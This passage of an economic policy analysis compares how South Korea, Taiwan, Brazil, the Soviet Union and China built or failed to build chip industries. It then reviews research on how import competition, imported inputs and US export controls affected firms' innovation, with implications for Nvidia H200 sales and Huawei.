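*Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) used patents to test whether engineers brought knowledge from their American employers to new ones in South Korea and Taiwan. It identified 28 engineers who had patented chip inventions for employers in the United States and later for employers in South Korea or Taiwan, with 72 patents from before the move and 82 from after it. It compared the older patents that the engineers' new patents cited with similar patents that they didn't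 cite. The new patents cited the work of the engineers' old American employers more often than the comparison would predict.

The sample is small and leaves out anyone who never filed a patent, which probably includes many of the people who knew how to run a production line. Citations also show what an engineer knew, not what the new employer learned. In a move within South Korea in 2001, a senior Samsung engineer joined Hynix, the company formed from Hyundai's and Goldstar's chip businesses, and brought over Samsung's system of mass production, which Hynix could not have learned by buying Samsung's chips. Shin, who interviewed the engineer, says this was crucial to Hynix's recovery.

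### Home markets and finished chips

| | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Chips imported | Most of what its electronics makers used, including microprocessors | Processors and other chips for its electronics makers |
| Licences | Memory designs from Micron, process technology from Sharp and Hitachi | A complete process from RCA, a newer one from Philips |
| Equipment | 97% imported in 1989 | Mostly imported |
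| People | Engineers hired in Silicon Valley | Staff trained at RCA, returning engineers, managers from TI and Philips |
| Who bought the output | About 90% went abroad, much of it for sale under foreign companies' names | Mainly foreign chip companies at first, later also Taiwanese designers |
| What the state paid for | Cheap loans to the groups in the 1970s, half of the 4M project | The RCA licence, training, the pilot factory, part of UMC and TSMC |

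South Korea's market was wide open to foreign chips in practice. In 1994 its factories made $8.5 billion of chips and exported 90% of them, while imports supplied about 76% of the chips the country used. Domestic and foreign chips rarely competed, because Korean factories made memory and Korean customers mostly needed other kinds of chips. In 1993 memory was 85% of the country's chip production but 19% of its chip demand.

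These figures give a rough idea of what protection could have added. If 76% of Korean demand was for foreign chips, total demand was about $3.5 billion, of which about $0.7 billion was for memory. Korean factories made about $7 billion of memory, ten times as much, so losing every memory sale at home would have cut their output by only a tenth. At Irwin and Klenow's average learning rate of 20%, a company with a tenth less experience has costs about 3% higher. The home market may have mattered more in 1984, when output was much smaller, although Shin writes that the industry began with virtually no domestic market.

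Imports did little harm to Korean memory makers because those companies needed the American market, not the Korean one. In 1988 about 70% of Korean chip exports went to companies that sold them under their own names, and these customers were demanding. Samsung's 256K chip had to pass IBM's quality tests, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The Key Figures Behind Korea's D-RAM Success*. Taiwan relied even less on its home market at first, but by 1999 its chip designers had a fifth of the world market and were a large group of local customers for its foundries.

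This limits how far the two countries' experience applies to Huawei, which sells nearly all its accelerators in China. Samsung could lose every customer at home with little effect on its total sales, whereas Huawei would have to replace lost Chinese sales with exports, which it has hardly begun. The crowding-out argument is therefore more serious for China than it was for South Korea or Taiwan.

The argument that companies learn chipmaking by using imported chips looks weak in both South Korea and Taiwan, at least for finished chips. Korean companies had used imported chips for almost twenty years by 1983, but wafer processing was still a tiny part of the industry. Progress came soon after they bought designs and process technology, hired engineers and installed foreign machines. Finished chips helped mainly by keeping the electronics business going, which paid for the chip factories and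 gave Samsung a reason to want its own supply. The nearest Chinese equivalents are internet companies that buy Nvidia's accelerators and also design their own.

American controls now block most of the methods that worked for South Korea and Taiwan. SMIC can't buy the most advanced machines or license a leading American process, and since October 2022 US citizens and residents have needed a licence to help advanced Chinese chip factories. Selling China more H200s wouldn't lift any of these restrictions.

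## Countries that tried and did not catch up

Brazil, the Soviet Union and China spent years trying to build their own computer and chip industries, and by 2018 none had caught up. Brazil shut out foreign computers. The United States and its allies kept much of their best technology from the Soviet Union. China imported chips fairly freely but couldn't always buy the machines to make them.

### Brazil's reserved market

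In 1977 Brazil's military government began reserving the country's small-computer market for Brazilian companies. IBM could make mainframes in Brazil, but no foreign company could make microcomputers, the desktop machines that would soon make up most of the market. The Brazilian companies copied American designs, and by the mid-1980s most of their sales were clones of the IBM PC, built around Intel processors. The protected companies therefore depended on foreign chips, much as Huawei's Chinese-designed accelerators depended on dies from TSMC.

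Luzio and Greenstein (1995), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, estimated that Brazilian computers were three to five years behind foreign ones in what a buyer got for the money. According to their 1993 working paper, they collected the advertised prices of 513 Brazilian models from a São Paulo newspaper between 1984 and 1992 and estimated how much each feature, such as memory or disk space, added to the price. They then calculated that the same machine would cost 70% to 100% more in Brazil than in the United States. Brazilian computers improved quickly, but foreign ones improved faster, and the lag grew from about four years in 1985 to more than five in 1990.

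Luzio and Greenstein estimate that Brazilian buyers lost the equivalent of nearly 20% of what they spent on microcomputers. They had estimated a third in the working paper. Neither figure includes the productivity companies lost by not having better computers.

Inspectors could easily check big companies and government offices, so these had to buy Brazilian computers. Small buyers turned to smugglers, who by one estimate supplied 65% of the PC market by 1991. Brazilian computer makers exported nothing, so their only customers were buyers who had no choice. The makers also had to buy Brazilian components, such as transistors and capacitors, at two to five times world prices. Both the computer makers and their suppliers had state-guaranteed demand, and neither became competitive.

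Fernando Collor became president in 1990 and promised to end the policy within about two years. Brazilian companies cut prices and closed their weakest product lines. Adjusted for quality, dollar prices had been falling by 4.6% a quarter and now fell by 15%. In inflation-adjusted Brazilian currency, the quarterly decline rose only from 6.6% to 9.4%, so exchange rates explain some of the jump. Some of the rest probably came from companies clearing stock, because buyers had stopped ordering while they waited for imports.

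Foreign competition made Brazilian computers better value, but it also hurt domestic companies, as the crowding-out argument predicts. Even after thirteen years of protection, they could not survive without it. Several went into steep decline. Many engineers lost their jobs, and those who stayed ended up as sales staff for joint ventures with foreign companies.

### The Soviet Union copies Intel and IBM

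The Western allies restricted technology sales to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom. The Soviet bloc copied technology it couldn't buy. Its Ryad mainframes followed IBM's designs, and most of its microprocessors followed designs from Intel and other American companies.

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a secret report released in 2010, compares the dates when equivalent American and Soviet products first reached customers. Soviet copies of American microprocessors arrived four to seven years after the originals. The Soviet Union was three to five years behind in memory chips and about a decade behind in magnetic disks. The CIA thought that accounting for volume and quality would add several years to the gap, and it expected the Soviet Union to fall further behind. Asia Times puts the lag in electronics at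 seven to ten years by the late 1980s, though it may not be measuring the same thing.

Soviet chip makers had almost no foreign competition at home, but they produced very little. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000 chips. The agency noted that American companies credited much of their high yields to volume, because a company that mass-produces chips can quickly find which steps are spoiling them. At the 20% learning rate that Irwin and Klenow found for memory, a maker with a hundredth of its rival's experience has costs more than four times as high. The real handicap was smaller, because no single Western company made all 60 million chips, but it was still large.

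A closed market gives a chip maker volume only if buyers there want a lot of chips. Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US* quotes the historian Chris Miller as saying that America's huge civilian market paid for its research and that the Soviet Union had no equivalent. Soviet officials also limited access to computers, partly because they feared that people would use them against the state.

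The Soviet Union sometimes got complete foreign factories. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a plant in Yerevan that made plated-wire memory, an expensive type that resists radiation. The plant could make 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, under 5% of its capacity. According to the CIA's information, the cause was the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese machines. The Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory the same year it handed over the plant, so the Soviet Union had bought a factory for a product already in decline.

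### How much did CoCom matter?

Most analysts blame the Soviet chip lag far more on the Soviet system than on export controls. The CIA's explanations were nearly all domestic: central planning, secrecy that kept engineers from learning about each other's work, managers who chased quotas at the expense of quality, and design institutes cut off from the factories. Gustafson's 1981 RAND study, *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, concluded that these internal obstacles "dwarf those of the most stringent embargo" the West could devise.

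Gustafson's best evidence comes from industries where the Soviet Union could buy what it wanted. It imported whole chemical plants and many machine tools but didn't learn to develop better ones itself. Gustafson suspected that the imports had made things worse by removing the pressure to reform. Industries that were already strong, such as welding and heavy electrical equipment, learned quickly from foreign technology, as Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity would predict. Gustafson therefore argued that export controls were most worthwhile where Soviet skills were already high.

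*U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023) reviewed later work and reached a similar view. Even studies designed to find an effect of the controls on Soviet technology found little. The United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them again about ten years later, and the Soviet Union never closed the gap. This is a limited test, because the United States kept the most sensitive technologies under control throughout.

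The CoCom embargo also had gaps. Soviet intelligence employed several thousand officers to collect Western technology, and other countries openly sold the Soviet Union much of what it wanted. In 1979 the United States exported $183 million of high technology to the Soviet Union, about a tenth of the value of the advanced machinery that West Germany, France and Japan sold it. We therefore can't tell from the Soviet case what a tight embargo would have done.

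The controls did have some influence. Cappiello's history thesis *Minding the Gap* (2010) argues that changes in Western controls in the 1960s changed Soviet technology policy. Gustafson couldn't tell whether the Soviet computer industry copied Western designs because of the controls or because its leaders wanted independence. The CIA thought that more foreign factories or detailed production know-how would narrow particular gaps, at least for a while. The planning system probably explains most of the Soviet lag, but nobody has quantified the rest.

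This gives only modest support to the view that controls on China don't matter. Levin and colleagues say that Chinese companies are generally better than Soviet ones were at using American technology. If Gustafson is right about strong industries, losing access should hurt China more than it hurt the Soviet Union.

### China before 2018

China made its first integrated circuit in 1965. *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (VerWey, 2019) reports that China's chip industry was then far ahead of Taiwan's and South Korea's and, in the scholar Douglas Fuller's words, "at least as sophisticated as Japan". Then the Cultural Revolution interrupted the work. State laboratories did the research and state factories the manufacturing, usually in different places, so new technology rarely reached production.

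By 1985, after China had opened up to foreign trade, its chip factories had imported 24 second-hand production lines for 1.3 billion yuan, about $480 million at the time. Only one of the factories met its targets. An American researcher who visited a Shanghai factory in the mid-1980s found it making chips that were 10 to 15 years out of date, with yields of 20% to 40%.

The government then concentrated its money on a few companies with foreign partners. Project 908, which began under the 1991–95 plan, gave about 2 billion yuan to Huajing, which ran the one successful factory, and paired it with the American company Lucent. The project took eight years to go from idea to production, and by then its chips were obsolete.

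Project 909, in the late 1990s, avoided the delays. Huahong, a state-owned company, put $500 million into a joint venture with NEC of Japan, which contributed $200 million. NEC copied the layout of one of its own factories and staffed the new one mostly with Japanese engineers, so the venture produced memory chips on time. But the Chinese side learned much less than Taiwan's engineers had at RCA, because NEC guarded even its older technology. When memory prices fell, the venture lost 700 million yuan in one year, and Huahong later changed its partner and its business.

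Imports don't explain these failures well. Closing the market wouldn't fix a factory with a 20% yield, or one whose chips are out of date when they appear. VerWey mostly blames poor management in state companies, wasted money and a shortage of skilled engineers. Foreign companies may have made the shortage worse, because Chinese engineers who wanted to do advanced work went abroad or joined a foreign company's Chinese operation. That is a kind of crowding out, but it works through hiring and would have happened even if China had imported no chips.

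Open imports also didn't stop China's chip production from growing. The chips China made were worth about 15% of the chips it used in 1999 and 33% in 2015. But foreign companies still supplied roughly 90% of the chips China used, so much of the growth was probably in foreign-owned factories.

The effect of equipment limits is harder to judge. A 2002 US government report found that American agencies aimed to keep China two generations behind the leading chipmakers, and in 2019 VerWey judged Chinese companies to be one to two generations behind, or more. The controls may not explain that gap, because the 2002 report also found that China could get chipmaking equipment anyway, since no other country in the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, saw a reason to refuse. Much of what Chinese factories wanted in the 1990s was too old for the controls to cover. The controls did affect whom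 China could learn from. Huahong turned down IBM and Rockwell as partners because it feared they wouldn't get permission to export the machines, and chose NEC instead.

SMIC is the best evidence that management mattered. A Taiwanese engineer who had worked at Texas Instruments founded it in Shanghai in 2000, with foreign owners, and it recruited experienced ethnic Chinese engineers from the United States, Taiwan and Singapore. It began volume production in 2002 and became China's most advanced chipmaker and one of the world's five largest foundries. China's market was at least as open to foreign chips as before, and the United States still controlled exports of chipmaking equipment. But SMIC also had a long tax holiday, loans from state banks and a much bigger Chinese electronics industry to sell to, so its success was not due to better management alone.

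### The cases side by side

| Case | Foreign chips at home | Foreign technology and equipment | Export customers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1960s–1980s | Restricted until the mid-1970s, then few sales | Open | Yes | Led the world in memory |
| South Korea, from 1983 | Open in practice | Open | Yes, for most output | Led the world in memory |
| Taiwan, from 1976 | Open | Open | Yes | Led the world in foundries |
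| Brazil, 1977–1990 (computers) | Computers closed, processors imported | Foreign companies shut out, designs copied | None | Three to five years behind, collapsed when the market opened |
| Soviet Union, 1960s–1980s | Mostly closed | Restricted, with leaks | Mainly allied countries | Fell further behind |
| China's state projects, 1980s–2002 | Largely open | Partly open | Few | Far behind |
| SMIC, 2000–2018 | Largely open | Partly open | Some | Large, but behind the leaders |

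Countries have both succeeded and failed at building chip industries with open markets and with protected ones. Japan succeeded while keeping foreign chips out, but Brazil failed while keeping out foreign computers. South Korea and Taiwan succeeded while letting foreign chips in. China also let them in, but its state projects failed.

The other two columns fit the outcomes much better. All three countries that caught up could buy foreign technology and machines, and all three sold abroad. Across all three columns, China today most resembles the Soviet Union, but that comparison is a poor basis for a forecast because China has the big civilian market and competing private companies that the Soviet Union lacked.

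The table also can't show whether foreign technology or export customers mattered more, because the successful countries had both. They may have had both because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were American allies, so American companies could license technology to them and buy their chips. Exports are also partly a result of success, since foreign customers only buy chips that are good enough.

With only six countries, a perfect match between a trait and success is weak evidence. Three of the six caught up. If a trait belongs to three of the six at random, there is a 1 in 20 chance that they are the three that caught up. A historian who considers 20 unrelated traits of that kind, such as climate, religion or type of government, should expect about one to match perfectly by chance.

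The list also leaves out cases that do not fit the pattern. One is Chartered Semiconductor, a state-backed foundry in Singapore that could buy foreign machines and sold mainly to foreign customers. It started in 1987, the same year as TSMC, but fell far behind, and an Abu Dhabi investment company bought it in 2009.

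## Studies of firms that faced more imports

With only a handful of countries, it's hard to tell which of their many differences mattered. Trade economists have a better chance because they can compare thousands of firms, only some of which faced a surge of imports. None of the studies here is about accelerators, but together they cover both imports that compete with domestic products and imports that domestic firms use as inputs. An H200 competes with Huawei's Ascend chips, but internet companies also use it to produce their own services, so the same shipment can hurt Huawei and help DeepSeek.

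### How the studies isolate cause

Buyers import more when domestic makers are weak, so a simple comparison might make imports look like the cause of a weakness that was there first. A boom in demand can also raise both imports and domestic research, which makes imports look helpful. Economists therefore look for a change in imports that was unrelated to the domestic firms, such as the end of an old quota, and compare firms exposed to the change with similar firms that weren't.

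Suppose two groups of firms each file 100 patents a year before a quota ends. Afterwards, the firms that face more imports file 90 a year and the others file 120. The estimated effect of the imports is a loss of 30 patents a year, assuming the more exposed firms would otherwise have reached 120 too. Researchers check this assumption by seeing whether the two groups had similar trends in patenting before the quota ended. The method measures only the difference between the groups, so it misses any effect that imports have on both.

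### Imports as rivals

*Trade Induced Technical Change?* (Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, 2015) studied firms in twelve European countries from 1996 to 2007, partly by using the end of Europe's quotas on clothing and textiles. The quotas dated from the 1950s and ended after China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. They covered 77% of cotton fabrics but only 2% of wool fabrics, for historical reasons unrelated to either industry's recent technology. When they ended, Chinese imports of the affected goods rose by 240% on average.

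Across manufacturing, firms filed about 3.2% more patents for each 10-percentage-point rise in China's share of imports. In clothing and textiles, the estimate based on the quotas was about 20%. Firms more exposed to Chinese imports also bought more computers and became more productive, but they cut jobs. Bloom and colleagues calculated that Chinese imports explained about 15% of the improvement in European technology between 2000 and 2007.

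Imports from rich countries had no significant effect on innovation, which is more relevant to Huawei than the main result. Chinese goods were mostly cheap and simple, so a European firm could escape the competition by making something better, but a Chinese chip maker can't escape Nvidia that way.

The European patent result has also held up badly. Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On "Trade Induced Technical Change"*, found that patents per firm fell by 94% between 2000 and 2005 both in the textile industries that had quotas and in those that didn't. The fall appeared because the data left out recent applications that were still pending. Many firms had no patents, so Bloom and colleagues added one to every count before calculating growth, and this produced most of the apparent advantage of firms in the industries with quotas. Patents per firm in those industries went from 0.72 to 0.04, which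 became a fall of 39%, from 1.72 to 1.04. In the other industries they went from 1.97 to 0.11, which became a fall of 63%, from 2.97 to 1.11.

Campbell and Mau also corrected coding errors in the one test that didn't need this adjustment. They found no significant effect on patents in some versions and a negative effect in the version that Bloom and colleagues had intended to run. In *A reply to Campbell and Mau* (2021), Bloom and colleagues answered that patents were only one of their nine results. The others, on computers, productivity and the shift of jobs towards more advanced firms, provide little evidence on whether imports lead firms to invent more.

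In the United States, Chinese competition reduced patenting. In *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) matched American patents to publicly listed companies and followed them from 1991 to 2007. They isolated the effect of imports in three ways. The first used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, which shows where Chinese factories were improving regardless of what was happening to American firms. The second used a change in 2000 that removed the risk of American tariffs on Chinese goods returning to 1930s levels. The third used the end of the textile quotas, as Bloom and colleagues had done.

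All three gave similar results. Firms with exposure one standard deviation higher (roughly a typical difference between firms) filed about 10% to 14% fewer patents. Research spending also fell by about 1% for each additional percentage point of import competition. The losses were concentrated in weaker firms. For each additional point, firms with less machinery and equipment per worker than their industry's average filed about 2.4% fewer patents, while patenting by better-equipped firms barely changed.

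The main objection to the American result is that it depends on how one treats computers and chemicals. Computer makers patented more and more while Chinese computer imports surged, so the raw figures show no clear harm from imports. The harm appears only after adjusting for trends in the two industries. Autor and colleagues defend the adjustment well. Both trends began before the imports arrived, and comparing patenting in 1991–2007 with 1975–91 shows a negative effect even without the adjustment.

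Autor and colleagues suggest that the European and American results differ because American industries have wider gaps between their best and worst firms, and competition discourages firms that are far behind. The results may also differ because both studies measured imports by industry, which combines goods that compete with a firm's products and goods the firm uses as inputs. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2024), in *Opposing Firm-Level Responses to the China Shock*, distinguished the two using French customs records. They measured how much China's share of French imports grew for the products each firm exported in 1999, and separately for the products it imported. A maker of women's jackets was hurt when Chinese jackets arrived, while a firm that embroidered imported trousers gained from cheaper trousers.

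When China's share of the goods a French firm sold rose by 10 percentage points, the firm's most valuable patents, those filed in Europe, the United States and Japan, fell by about 9%. Again, the damage was mostly at firms with low productivity. Those firms would have filed a third more patent applications without the competition, but they filed so few that the national total would have risen by only 4%.

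*The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* (Aghion, Blundell and colleagues, 2009) explains why weak firms respond differently. It examines foreign companies that set up new operations in Britain, using Thatcher-era policy reforms to isolate the effect of their arrival. The threat of advanced entrants raised innovation in industries close to the technological frontier and discouraged it in industries far behind.

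Suppose an improvement costs 30 and raises a company's profit from 100 to 140, so it is worth making. Then a foreign company with the best technology threatens to take the whole market from any company behind it. A company one step behind can catch up by improving, which lets it keep the market and end up with 110 instead of nothing. A company three steps behind would spend the 30 and lose the market anyway, so it stops trying.

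Guaranteed state demand would make the improvement worthwhile for the lagging firm only if it covered more than three-quarters of the market, unless the government also paid for the research or insisted on better products. With 60% of the market guaranteed, the improvement raises the firm's profit from 60 to 84, a gain of 24, which is less than the cost of 30. Brazil's computer makers had guaranteed buyers and still fell further behind.

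The British evidence is weaker for this purpose because a foreign company that opens a factory hires local workers and buys from local suppliers, so domestic firms may learn things from it that they can't learn from an imported chip. The reforms also changed the British companies themselves, so it is harder to be sure that entry caused the difference.

### The Napoleonic blockade

*Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) examines a case that the studies above don't cover, in which a country that was behind tried to shut imports out. During the wars of 1803 to 1815, Napoleon tried to keep British goods out of the French Empire, at a time when Britain led the world in mechanised cotton spinning. Smuggling continued, but the blockade pushed it from short northern routes to longer ones through southern Europe. Northern France therefore gained much more protection than the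 south, for reasons unrelated to cotton.

The better-protected regions increased their mechanised spinning capacity more, and they still did more mechanised spinning long after British goods returned. Their industry also produced more per head of population until the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later. In a 2014 version of the paper, Juhász reports that in 1850 France and Belgium, which had been part of the Empire, still had larger cotton-spinning industries than continental countries that the blockade hadn't protected.

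This is the best evidence in the section for Huang's view that keeping Nvidia out helps Huawei. It also resembles China's position in that the importing country's own ruler closed the market, as Beijing has done with the H200. But Juhász told the American Economic Association (2017) that companies now move technology and people between countries much more easily, so a country may be able to catch up without protection. Export controls partly undo that change for China, so the old case is more relevant to chips than to most modern industries.

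The comparison is much weaker for SMIC, which can't buy the machines it needs. French and Belgian workshops could copy British spinning machines, so a mill owner with a protected market could expand.

### Imports as inputs

India cut its tariffs sharply in the early 1990s, which made inputs much cheaper for some industries than for others. *Imported Intermediate Inputs and Domestic Product Growth* (Goldberg, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2010) compares firms across these industries and estimates that lower tariffs on inputs account for 31% of the new products that Indian firms introduced. A related paper by the same researchers reports that new products supplied a quarter of the growth in India's manufacturing output in the 1990s. If the products that came from cheaper inputs sold as well as other new ones, the tariff cuts explain about 8% of the total growth.

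Most of the benefit came from inputs that Indian firms hadn't been able to get before. Two-thirds of the surge in imported inputs was in products that India hadn't imported before the reforms. If accelerators work the same way, Chinese AI companies gain most from chips that are much better than anything Huawei sells, and less from chips that are only cheaper than Huawei's.

There are two problems with applying this result to innovation. A product counted as new if the firm hadn't made it before, even if companies elsewhere had made it for decades. India was also changing other business rules at the time, and comparing industries can't remove all the effects of those changes.

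Chinese firms reacted differently when their own inputs became cheaper. Liu and Qiu (2016), in *Intermediate input imports and innovation*, used data from 1998 to 2007 and found that Chinese firms innovated less after a large cut in input tariffs in 2002, which followed China's entry into the WTO. Cheaper inputs can encourage innovation by lowering the cost of research, or discourage it by letting firms buy foreign technology instead of developing their own, and the second effect was stronger. The French study had one similar result, which was that firms with better access to Chinese inputs were much less likely to introduce new products.

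The Indian and Chinese results are compatible, since a firm can use imported parts to make more products while inventing less of what goes into them. But joining the WTO brought Chinese firms more competition at home and easier exports as well as cheaper inputs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Import Policy Uncertainty and Innovation*, found that, apart from the effect of the tariff cuts, Chinese firms innovated less once they could count on importing. Some of the fall in innovation that Liu and Qiu found may therefore have come from secure supplies instead of low prices.

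Neither the US nor the Chinese government now offers Chinese buyers a secure supply of foreign accelerators. A company that lost access to the H20 in April 2025 has a reason to keep working on domestic alternatives even while using H200s. Imports should therefore discourage Chinese research less than they did after 2002, when firms could expect access to last.

Accelerators also differ from most of the inputs in these studies. Liu and Qiu looked at intermediate goods, the parts and materials that go into a product, while an accelerator is a capital good, a machine that a company uses for years. Mo, Qiu and colleagues point out that much research on imported inputs doesn't separate the two. High-bandwidth memory is a better match for the Indian and Chinese findings, because it goes into the finished accelerator. By analogy with India, importing it should let Huawei offer chips it couldn't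 otherwise make, though by analogy with China it should also reduce the effort that goes into developing memory at home.

### What this means for a chip maker far behind

| Study | Domestic firms compared with the foreign ones | Effect on innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, Europe | Ahead | More patents from rival imports, now in serious doubt |
| Autor and colleagues, United States | Ahead | Fewer patents from rival imports, mainly at weak firms |
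| Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, France | Ahead | Fewer patents from rival imports, mainly at weak firms |
| Aghion, Blundell and colleagues, Britain | Some industries close, others far behind | More innovation near the frontier, less far behind |
| Juhász, French Empire | Behind | More use of new machines under protection |
| Goldberg, Khandelwal and colleagues, India | Behind | More new products from imported inputs |
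| Liu and Qiu, China | Behind | Less innovation with cheaper inputs |

Judging by the evidence on rivals, a chip maker far behind Nvidia will do less research when better chips arrive, and will build more if its government blocks those chips. The three studies of Chinese exports support this less directly than they seem to, because their weak firms were weak compared with other firms in their own country, and the imports were cheap goods from a poorer country. The British and Napoleonic cases are closer to China's situation.

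Chinese companies also differ in how far behind they are. Huawei's designs may be close enough to the H200 for competition to spur the company on, while smaller accelerator designers are more likely to give up. SMIC is far behind TSMC, but it loses few orders while its factories are full. These studies don't cover sold-out industries like that, since a French clothing maker, for example, could have sold more jackets without Chinese imports.

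The size of the effects doesn't carry over to accelerators either. Thousands of Chinese companies made the clothing that reached Europe, and none could ruin a French competitor by cutting prices. Nvidia sells most of the world's accelerators at high margins, so it could cut its prices in China for years if it thought that would hold Huawei back. It could also raise them if Huawei fell behind. The textile data contain no examples of either strategy.

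Beijing subsidizes its chip makers partly because it fears losing access to foreign chips, so a change in imports also changes the subsidies, and a researcher would have trouble separating the two even with perfect data. There is also no comparison group like the wool weavers, because no group of Chinese accelerator makers faced neither imports nor controls. Studies of firms cut off by an exporting government come closer to China's situation, though subsidies complicate those studies too.

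It is hard to infer the effects of H200 sales even from their timing. Europe's quotas ended on a schedule that governments had negotiated years earlier, but Trump reportedly approved the H200 because Huawei already offered comparable systems. If Huawei grows quickly while H200s are arriving, the cause may be the strength that led Washington to allow the sales.

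## Studies of firms cut off by export controls

Economists have studied two ways the United States has cut Chinese firms off from American technology. A 2007 rule restricted sales of particular goods to any Chinese firm, and the firms that lost access did much more research afterwards. Since 2018 the US government has also added hundreds of Chinese firms to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which nobody may sell controlled goods without a licence. Some economists find that listed firms did more research afterwards, some find that they did less and some find no change.

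Most of these controls cut off inputs that Chinese firms needed to make their own products. A ban on finished accelerators also removes a competitor of domestic chipmakers, so the results don't directly apply.

### The 2007 rule

In June 2007 the US government began requiring a licence to export certain goods with both civilian and military uses if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. Small exporters often couldn't tell which Chinese buyers had links to the army, so many avoided any sale that looked risky.

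The draft rule covered 77 categories of goods. After public comments, officials dropped 18 and kept 59, which gave economists an unusually good comparison group. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported goods in any of the 59 categories before 2007 with firms that had imported goods only in the 18 dropped categories. The sample covers about 10,000 firms from 2000 to 2013.

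The rule cut the exposed firms' imports of the controlled goods from the United States by 89.5% and from all countries by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers didn't make up the loss. Compared with the other firms, the exposed firms then spent 49.1% more on R&D, filed 41.3% more patent applications and had 30.4% more inventors named on at least one application that year. Applications rose by 65.1% in technologies related to the controlled goods and by 41.6% in others, so the firms did more than copy what they had lost. Their sales still fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7%.

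Firms that had done no R&D before 2007 increased their R&D about as much as firms that had. This is mildly surprising if Cohen and Levinthal are right that a firm needs prior research to learn from others. However, firms with earlier patents did increase their patenting more than firms without them.

The main doubt about these results is that officials chose the 59 categories mostly for their usefulness to the military, and Beijing had its own reasons to fund domestic versions of such goods. In 2006 it had also begun a fifteen-year plan to reduce China's dependence on foreign technology. Liu and colleagues compare firms in the same county and year, which removes differences in local policy but not national support for particular products.

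The study's own checks don't change the direction of the effect, but they make its size less certain. When the study pairs each exposed firm with a very similar unexposed one, the rise in R&D is no longer statistically significant, though the rise in patents is. A second method, which uses only firms with complete records, shows a clear rise in R&D spending but not in total patents.

Liu and colleagues also compared 1,321 Chinese companies that made the controlled goods with 677 that made the goods officials had dropped. Patent applications related to the controlled goods rose by 361%, while other applications hardly changed. The rise was from a very low base, from about one related application a year for every 50 suppliers to about one for every 11.

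Even that may be too high. The tax records that show who sold to whom begin in 2014, so Liu and colleagues had to assume that the same suppliers were in place before 2007. A company that invented a good substitute and won customers with it would be in the 2014 records, while one that tried and failed might not be.

### Firms on the Entity List

When an American company applies for a licence to sell to a firm on the Entity List, officials usually start by presuming they will refuse. Huawei joined the list in May 2019 and SMIC in December 2020.

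*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, identified 182 Entity List firms in a global patent database and compared those added between 2013 and 2019 with others in the same sector that had similar patent records. Being added to the list reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when each patent was weighted by how often later patents cited it. The larger drop in the weighted count means the patents that listed firms did file were probably weaker.

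Cao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in patents to the loss of American co-inventors. Between 2002 and 2012, US inventors contributed to about 6% of the patents that Chinese applicants won at home and about a third of those they won in America, Europe or through the international system. After being put on the list, firms worked with fewer American inventors. The 2024 version of *Technological Decoupling?* attributes the fall in patents "entirely" to firms that had worked with Americans before, and the 2025 revision changes this to "primarily". Firms with no American partners filed no fewer patents, and by some measures filed more. The strongest tenth of innovators in each industry also lost less than the others.

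Cao and colleagues add one to every patent count before taking logarithms. Bloom and colleagues did much the same before Campbell and Mau showed that this adjustment could give badly misleading results. The World Bank result looks more reliable because it also appears when they use a method that doesn't need the adjustment and when they count only firms that patented in a given year.

Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, studied R&D spending instead of patents. They used data from 2015 to 2022 on manufacturing and information technology firms traded on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges. They matched each Entity List firm with a similar one based on productivity, capital per worker, state ownership and past subsidies. Entity List firms' R&D spending showed no statistically significant change in the year they were added or the year after. Their total assets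 fell by about 6%, and their government subsidies rose by about 23%.

The fall in assets could explain part of the disagreement, because several earlier studies measured R&D intensity, or R&D spending as a share of assets. If a firm with assets of 100 million yuan keeps its R&D spending at 5 million while its assets shrink by 6%, its R&D intensity rises from 5.0% to 5.3%. An economist who looked only at the ratio would wrongly report a 6% increase in research effort. However, Hayakawa and Yang found no clear fall in assets with their other method, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

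One review covers four such studies, including a World Bank paper. Of the other three, Anwar and colleagues (2024) and Shen and colleagues (2024) found that Entity List firms increased their R&D intensity or their patenting. Hu and colleagues (2024), using data from 2013 to 2022, found higher R&D intensity but little or no effect on the number of patents. *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, by Yu, Wang and Zhang, used data on publicly traded firms from 2010 to 2017. It found that innovation fell at first, partly because firms had to use worse imported parts and had less money for R&D, but that over the longer run the controls pushed firms to do more research of their own.

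| Study | Firms that lost access | Years | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of the goods restricted in 2007 | 2000–2013 | R&D up 49.1%, patents up 41.3% |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List firms with patents | 2006–2021 | Patents down 9.9% |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded Entity List firms | 2015–2022 | No clear change in R&D |
| Hu and colleagues | Entity List firms | 2013–2022 | R&D intensity up, patents little changed |
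| Yu and colleagues | Publicly traded firms | 2010–2017 | Less innovation at first, more R&D later |

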